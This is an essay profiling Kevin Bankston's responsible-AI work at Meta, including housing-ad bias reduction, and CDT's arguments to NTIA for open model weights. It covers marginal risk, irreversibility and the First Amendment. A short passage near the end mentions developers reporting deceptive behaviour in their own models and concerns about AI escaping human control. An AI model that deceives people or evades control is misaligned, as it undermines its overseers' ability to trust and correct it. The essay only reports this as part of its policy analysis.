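Bankston told the IAPP that Sherman gave him the resources to build a team that could argue for responsible AI inside the company. The team wrote clearer principles for making decisions, which they called pillars. They also helped clarify how the company reviewed products, and showed product teams where to find help with hard questions about AI. Bankston was also a founding leader of the Responsible AI product organisation, which worked on the AI systems.

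In an article on AI governance, Facebook described what are almost certainly the same five pillars: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. They drew heavily on ethics guidelines written for the European Commission and on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bankston's team therefore seems to have adapted an existing consensus to the company more than it invented a new approach.

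Meta's later account, *Responsible AI*, presents the same five ideas as core values and illustrates them with projects. For example, Meta built more diverse datasets, and in 2022 it assembled a team to stop its systems from making offensive associations between topics. Bankston talked more about who reviewed a product and whom its developers could ask. Neither account includes a product that the reviewers stopped, so it is hard to tell how much power they had.

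Principles this broad leave most of the work of applying them undone. Facebook's *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* (2021) acknowledged that no single measure of fairness could suit every product. In *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook*, two of the company's managers, Bogen and Corbett-Davies, wrote that the Responsible AI team had applied its methods to an initial set of systems, but that best practices for more complex ones were still emerging. The principles can also conflict. To find out whether a system treats racial groups equally, a company needs information about its users' race, which many users would rather it did not collect.

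### The housing advertisements

The company faced this problem in a dispute that began just before Bankston arrived. On 28 March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. HUD alleged that advertisers could use Facebook's tools to exclude groups of people from seeing their ads. It also alleged that even if an advertiser chose a broad audience, Facebook's own software predicted who would respond and might not show the ad to a diverse group.

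This can happen without anyone intending it. Ads compete in an automatic auction for each space on a user's screen, and the result depends partly on how likely that user is to respond. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a housing ad with a low bid may be shown mostly to men. Meta accepts that people's interests, their activity and competition from other ads can skew delivery even when the advertiser's choices are neutral. Deleting race from the software would not solve this, because interests and location partly reveal race. It would also leave the company unable to check whether any remedy had worked.

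In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over the same conduct and settled the case at once. Meta agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the act, and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, which it introduced for housing ads in January 2023.

Meta estimated users' race instead of asking for it, using a technique called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain postal district. Someone with that surname in that district then has an estimated 80 percent chance of being Black. The guess will often be wrong for one person, but Meta only needed totals, and adding up the probabilities for everyone who saw an ad gives an estimate of the audience's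 racial mix. Meta also added random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy.

The system then compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone who was eligible to see it. If women make up half the eligible audience but 70 percent of the viewers so far, the difference is 20 percentage points. The system adjusts the ad's bids in later auctions to reduce the difference, and keeps measuring as the ad runs. Under targets agreed with the Justice Department, Meta had until the end of 2023 to bring the difference down to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the housing ads covered when measured by sex, and for 81 percent by estimated race.

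These targets are demanding, but the method has limits. Errors in the racial estimates do not always cancel out. For instance, the software may misclassify Black families in mostly white districts as white, and those families may also respond differently to housing ads. The system also compares viewers with the audience the advertiser selected, so it will reproduce any imbalance already in that audience.

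It is not clear how much of this was Bankston's work. Bryant lists the search for a way to detect and reduce bias without demographic data as part of Bankston's experience at Meta, and connects it with HUD's case. This is evidence that he took part in the effort, but not that he invented the method. A speaker biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance credits Miranda Bogen with driving large-scale efforts at Meta to measure and reduce bias in AI products. Meta (2023) described its responsible AI work, which included ad delivery, as the product of a cross-disciplinary team. Bankston presumably worked more on which ways of measuring race were acceptable than on the software that adjusted the bids.

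### After he left

Bankston left in 2023, and that November Meta broke up the Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI. There is a case for putting the team's members next to the engineers whose work they are meant to improve, but they no longer had a separate team from which to disagree with those engineers.

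Other parts lasted longer. Meta still had a director for AI policy and governance in 2024, according to *Polina Zvyagina*, SXSW's conference biography of the woman who held the post. The housing ad system had firmer protection because a court oversaw the settlement until June 2026, so Meta could not simply abandon it the way it could dissolve a team it had set up voluntarily.

In May 2025 reporters obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 percent of Meta's product risk reviews. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, nevertheless argued that AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so it would miss new risks and copy Meta's past willingness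 to release harmful products. The first half of this argument is weak now because AI systems can find problems that nobody has shown them. The second half is still a fair worry if Meta uses its old approvals as the standard.

They also pointed out that automation removes employees who might object or become whistleblowers, which matters to anyone who, like Bankston, hopes to change a company from within. But their own evidence shows that human reviewers are not enough either. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved a document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji therefore wanted regulators to require risk assessments and make companies publish them, so that outsiders could check them.

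## What has he argued about AI since returning to the Center for Democracy & Technology?

CDT launched its AI Governance Lab in autumn 2023, soon after Bankston returned. Bankston became its senior advisor, and his former Meta colleague Miranda Bogen became its founding director. CDT also recruited outside advisors, including Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models.

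Bankston told Bryant that the Lab focused less on lobbying policymakers directly than on developing practices and standards that could later support policy proposals. Its first major report, 120 pages long according to a May 2024 newsletter from CDT (2024), addressed how to measure bias without demographic data, a problem he and Bogen had encountered at Meta.

### Which risk, in which use

Bankston told Bryant that he was eager for sensible AI rules as soon as possible, but that trying to write them broadly or vaguely would probably waste a lot of people's time. He would rather drop the question of whether to regulate AI and ask which specific risk worries people, in which use of which kind of model. He would also ask what data and technology could reduce that risk, and what would make companies deploy the remedy.

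His two wishes conflict. He also said that nobody yet knew what was practical in detecting and reducing AI risks, and that there were too few experts to develop the methods, apply them or check that others had. If lawmakers wait for that knowledge and expertise, regulation won't come soon. He did not seem troubled by some delay. In IAPP's *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*, he denied that the United States was in a race with the European Union, which was then finishing its AI Act. He also said regulators should address fears about humanity's survival without neglecting the everyday AI systems already affecting people's lives.

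He thinks his years at Meta help him here, because he can now tell when a company is making excuses and when it really can't do what advocates want. This is plausible for a subject like biased advertising, where he saw the engineering problems himself. But outsiders have to take his word for it, and his knowledge goes out of date as the technology changes. He also told IAPP that he had learned how best to support employees who have to change their leaders' minds, and that lesson may stay useful for longer.

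### The campaign for open models

Bankston's main AI campaign has been about whether developers should be free to publish their models. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves. An open foundation model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately or retrain it, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Many open models are not "open source" in the strict sense, because their licences forbid certain uses.

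In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered a study of open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024. Another part of the department was discussing export controls on large language models. Publishing a model's weights on the internet makes them available in every country, so an export control could amount to a ban on publication.

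Mozilla and CDT drafted a joint response, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. They sent the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), to the commerce secretary on 25 March. Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it. Signatories included EFF and Fight for the Future, as well as ITIF and the R Street Institute, two think tanks that usually worry more about regulation than about corporate power. Bankston was one of two contacts for the letter but did not sign it. In the CDT newsletter, he named building this coalition as one of his proudest moments there, along with the 2013 surveillance transparency campaign.

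The signatories accepted that openness can sometimes make risks worse. They asked the government to act only on clear evidence that open models add to a risk, and to keep any remedies narrow. They also wanted better warning signs than the amount of computing power used in training, because nobody had shown that computing power predicts harm.

Two days later CDT (2024) filed 40 pages of its own comments. They list Bankston as the contact but don't name an author, so the arguments are CDT's, though he presumably had a large part in them.

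### What openness is good for

CDT's first concern was concentrated power. Training a large model is so expensive that a handful of companies could decide what their models will and won't output. A business that has a model's weights can change hosts, keep its data on its own machines and continue using a version after the developer has moved on to a newer one. Researchers had adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Southeast Asian languages that the main commercial models served badly. Others had turned Llama models into respectable chatbots for between $100 and $600.

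CDT admitted that openness doesn't end the concentration of power, since Google had gained more of it through its open source browser and phone software. CDT also noted in a footnote that Llama 2 was the only American model among the largest open ones on the public ranking it consulted. Restrictions on American weights would therefore have fallen heavily on Meta, Bankston's former employer. This is a reason to check CDT's arguments carefully, though it doesn't make them wrong.

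The case for outside scrutiny is stronger. An auditor of a closed model can only send it requests and read the answers. With the weights, the auditor can trace which part of a request produced an answer and search for failures much more efficiently. CDT cited a study that gave models statements in African American English and in standard English. GPT-4, a closed OpenAI model, was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants who used African American English. But the researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4 because they needed the probabilities of many possible next words, and OpenAI disclosed only the top five.

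This shows that auditors need better access, but a company could give it to them without releasing the weights to everybody. CDT encouraged research into intermediate forms of release, such as letting researchers test a model before publication, but it worried that companies would choose their own examiners. More than 300 researchers had also complained that AI companies were suspending accounts and changing their terms to deter some evaluations. A legal right of access for independent auditors might address both problems without giving criminals the model.

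### Measuring the added risk

In its own comments to NTIA, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) defined marginal risk as how much open models increase risk relative to closed models or older technologies like search engines. For example, a model that can write scam emails adds little danger if every fraudster already has a good template. CDT used the same idea but also compared open models with small specialised models that are already public and practically impossible to contain.

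CDT took its method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, with Bankston among the co-authors. The method has six steps. CDT didn't go through them in order, but its discussion of biological weapons supplies an answer to each:

| Step | Biological weapons, on CDT's evidence in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A group without a state's resources uses an open model to prepare an attack |
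| Assess the risk without open models | The group can find similar information on the internet |
| Assess existing defences | It still has to obtain materials and facilities, which is the main obstacle |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Two experiments found no statistically significant help from AI |
| Consider new defences | Suppliers screen orders for DNA, and health authorities detect outbreaks earlier |
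| State the assumptions | Future models may be more dangerous, and the government may hold secret evidence |

In one of the experiments, the research organisation RAND had teams play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and others with only the internet. The two groups' plans were about equally viable. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 and found mild improvements on two of five measures, too small to be statistically significant.

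Small experiments like these can easily miss a real effect, and the models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones tested. Both experiments also compared AI only with the internet, so they left out half of the question, which is whether an open model is more dangerous than a closed one. CDT then guessed that tests on chemical and nuclear weapons would have similar results, although nobody had published any.

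CDT was even more sceptical about the risk of AI systems deceiving people or escaping human control. It thought the arguments for this risk came more from philosophy than from evidence, though it did not dismiss the danger. That was a fair description of much of the literature in early 2024, but developers have since reported deceptive behaviour in their own models, so CDT's argument would now need revising.

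Another problem with the test is that its baseline moves. If officials compare each new open model with everything already available, including last year's open models, they may find only a small added risk each time, even if the total over five years is very large.

### No way to take it back

CDT conceded that a developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them. It described how Microsoft had tightened its filters after people used one of its tools to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, had blocked the user who made robocalls imitating Biden's voice. The publisher of an open model can't do either. It can release a corrected version, but people can keep the old one, and the publisher has no consistent way to see what they do with it.

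CDT answered that companies with closed models also miss plenty of abuse, and that researchers had found those models' safeguards fragile too. Both points were true, but a company that catches some abuse still does better than one that can't catch any. CDT itself cited a study in which Microsoft and OpenAI found attackers using language models as just another productivity tool, as evidence that AI had not yet transformed hacking. The companies knew this because they monitor their own services, so nobody could do the same study on a model that attackers run on their own computers.

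This also affects who should bear the burden of proof. CDT wanted evidence of harm before the government restricted anything. But no rule can remove a published model from circulation if it later proves dangerous, while a developer who has to wait three months for a test can still publish a harmless model afterwards. CDT replied that delay would hold back defenders, who can use the same models to find and patch software flaws, and that developers in China, France and the United Arab Emirates were publishing large models that American law couldn't stop. The second reply is a good argument against export controls imposed by one country, but it gives no reason to think the models are safe.

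CDT urged the government to invest in better tests and to watch for future models that crossed a threshold of serious added risk. In May, Bankston said only that the coalition was crossing its fingers. NTIA's report that July took much the same position as CDT, recommending that the government monitor open models and not restrict their weights for the time being.

### Are model weights speech?

CDT also argued that the First Amendment limits what the government can do about open models, even if it has a good policy reason. The argument goes back to the fight over encryption exports in the 1990s, which Bankston had written about at OTI.

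In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit had compared requiring a licence to publish encryption code with requiring one to publish mathematical equations. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it reaches an audience, which courts presume is unconstitutional.

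These precedents are weaker than CDT made them sound. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. CDT quoted the opinion at length and mentioned the withdrawal in a footnote. In *Junger*, the appeals court sent the dispute back to the trial judge without striking down the export rules.

Weights are also harder to defend than code, as CDT acknowledged. Nobody can read billions of numbers, and the earlier judges had thought it important that some programmers could read the software. CDT suggested that weights might deserve even more protection than code, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and can generate an enormous range of text and images. But a photocopier can reproduce just as wide a range, and that doesn't make the machine speech. CDT had a stronger argument in Americans' right to receive information. The government could respond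 that people can get similar answers from a closed model, but then a few companies would decide which answers to give, which is what CDT feared.

CDT then ranked the rules a government might try by how vulnerable they would be in court. A compulsory licence before publication would be the most vulnerable, especially without clear criteria, deadlines and a quick appeal. Requirements to disclose a model's training or performance would be safer, particularly if they covered only commercial publishers. Rules about specific uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a mortgage, would raise few difficulties, which fits Bankston's preference for regulating AI by context.

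Disclosure to the government before release is a harder case. CDT thought a court might see it as informal censorship, or might accept it as necessary for warning officials in time. Mandatory safety tests before publication would raise the same problem, and they are the most obvious remedy for model weights, which can't be recalled once published.

The constitutional argument depends on much the same evidence as the marginal risk test. Under *Junger*, the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. If researchers proved that a certain kind of open model substantially helped people build weapons, CDT's policy and legal arguments would both weaken.

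CDT's case for protecting weights rests partly on chatbots' answers, but courts have yet to settle whether even those answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit against a chatbot company over a teenager's death, CDT and EFF filed a friend-of-the-court brief arguing that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its developers and users, and that users have a right to receive it. EFF warned that the government might ban chatbots that criticise it if their output had no protection. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the judge was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that the output was speech, and the parties settled before the question was decided.

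The argument continued in September 2026, when the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held a panel on it. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what AI developers do is expressive, but that it would be wrong to treat all of it or none of it as speech. If courts agree with her, CDT will have to defend open weights against each rule separately. Kate Ruane, CDT's director of free expression, represented the organization on the panel. Bankston, who once ran CDT's free expression work, covers the subject in his course at Georgetown Law.
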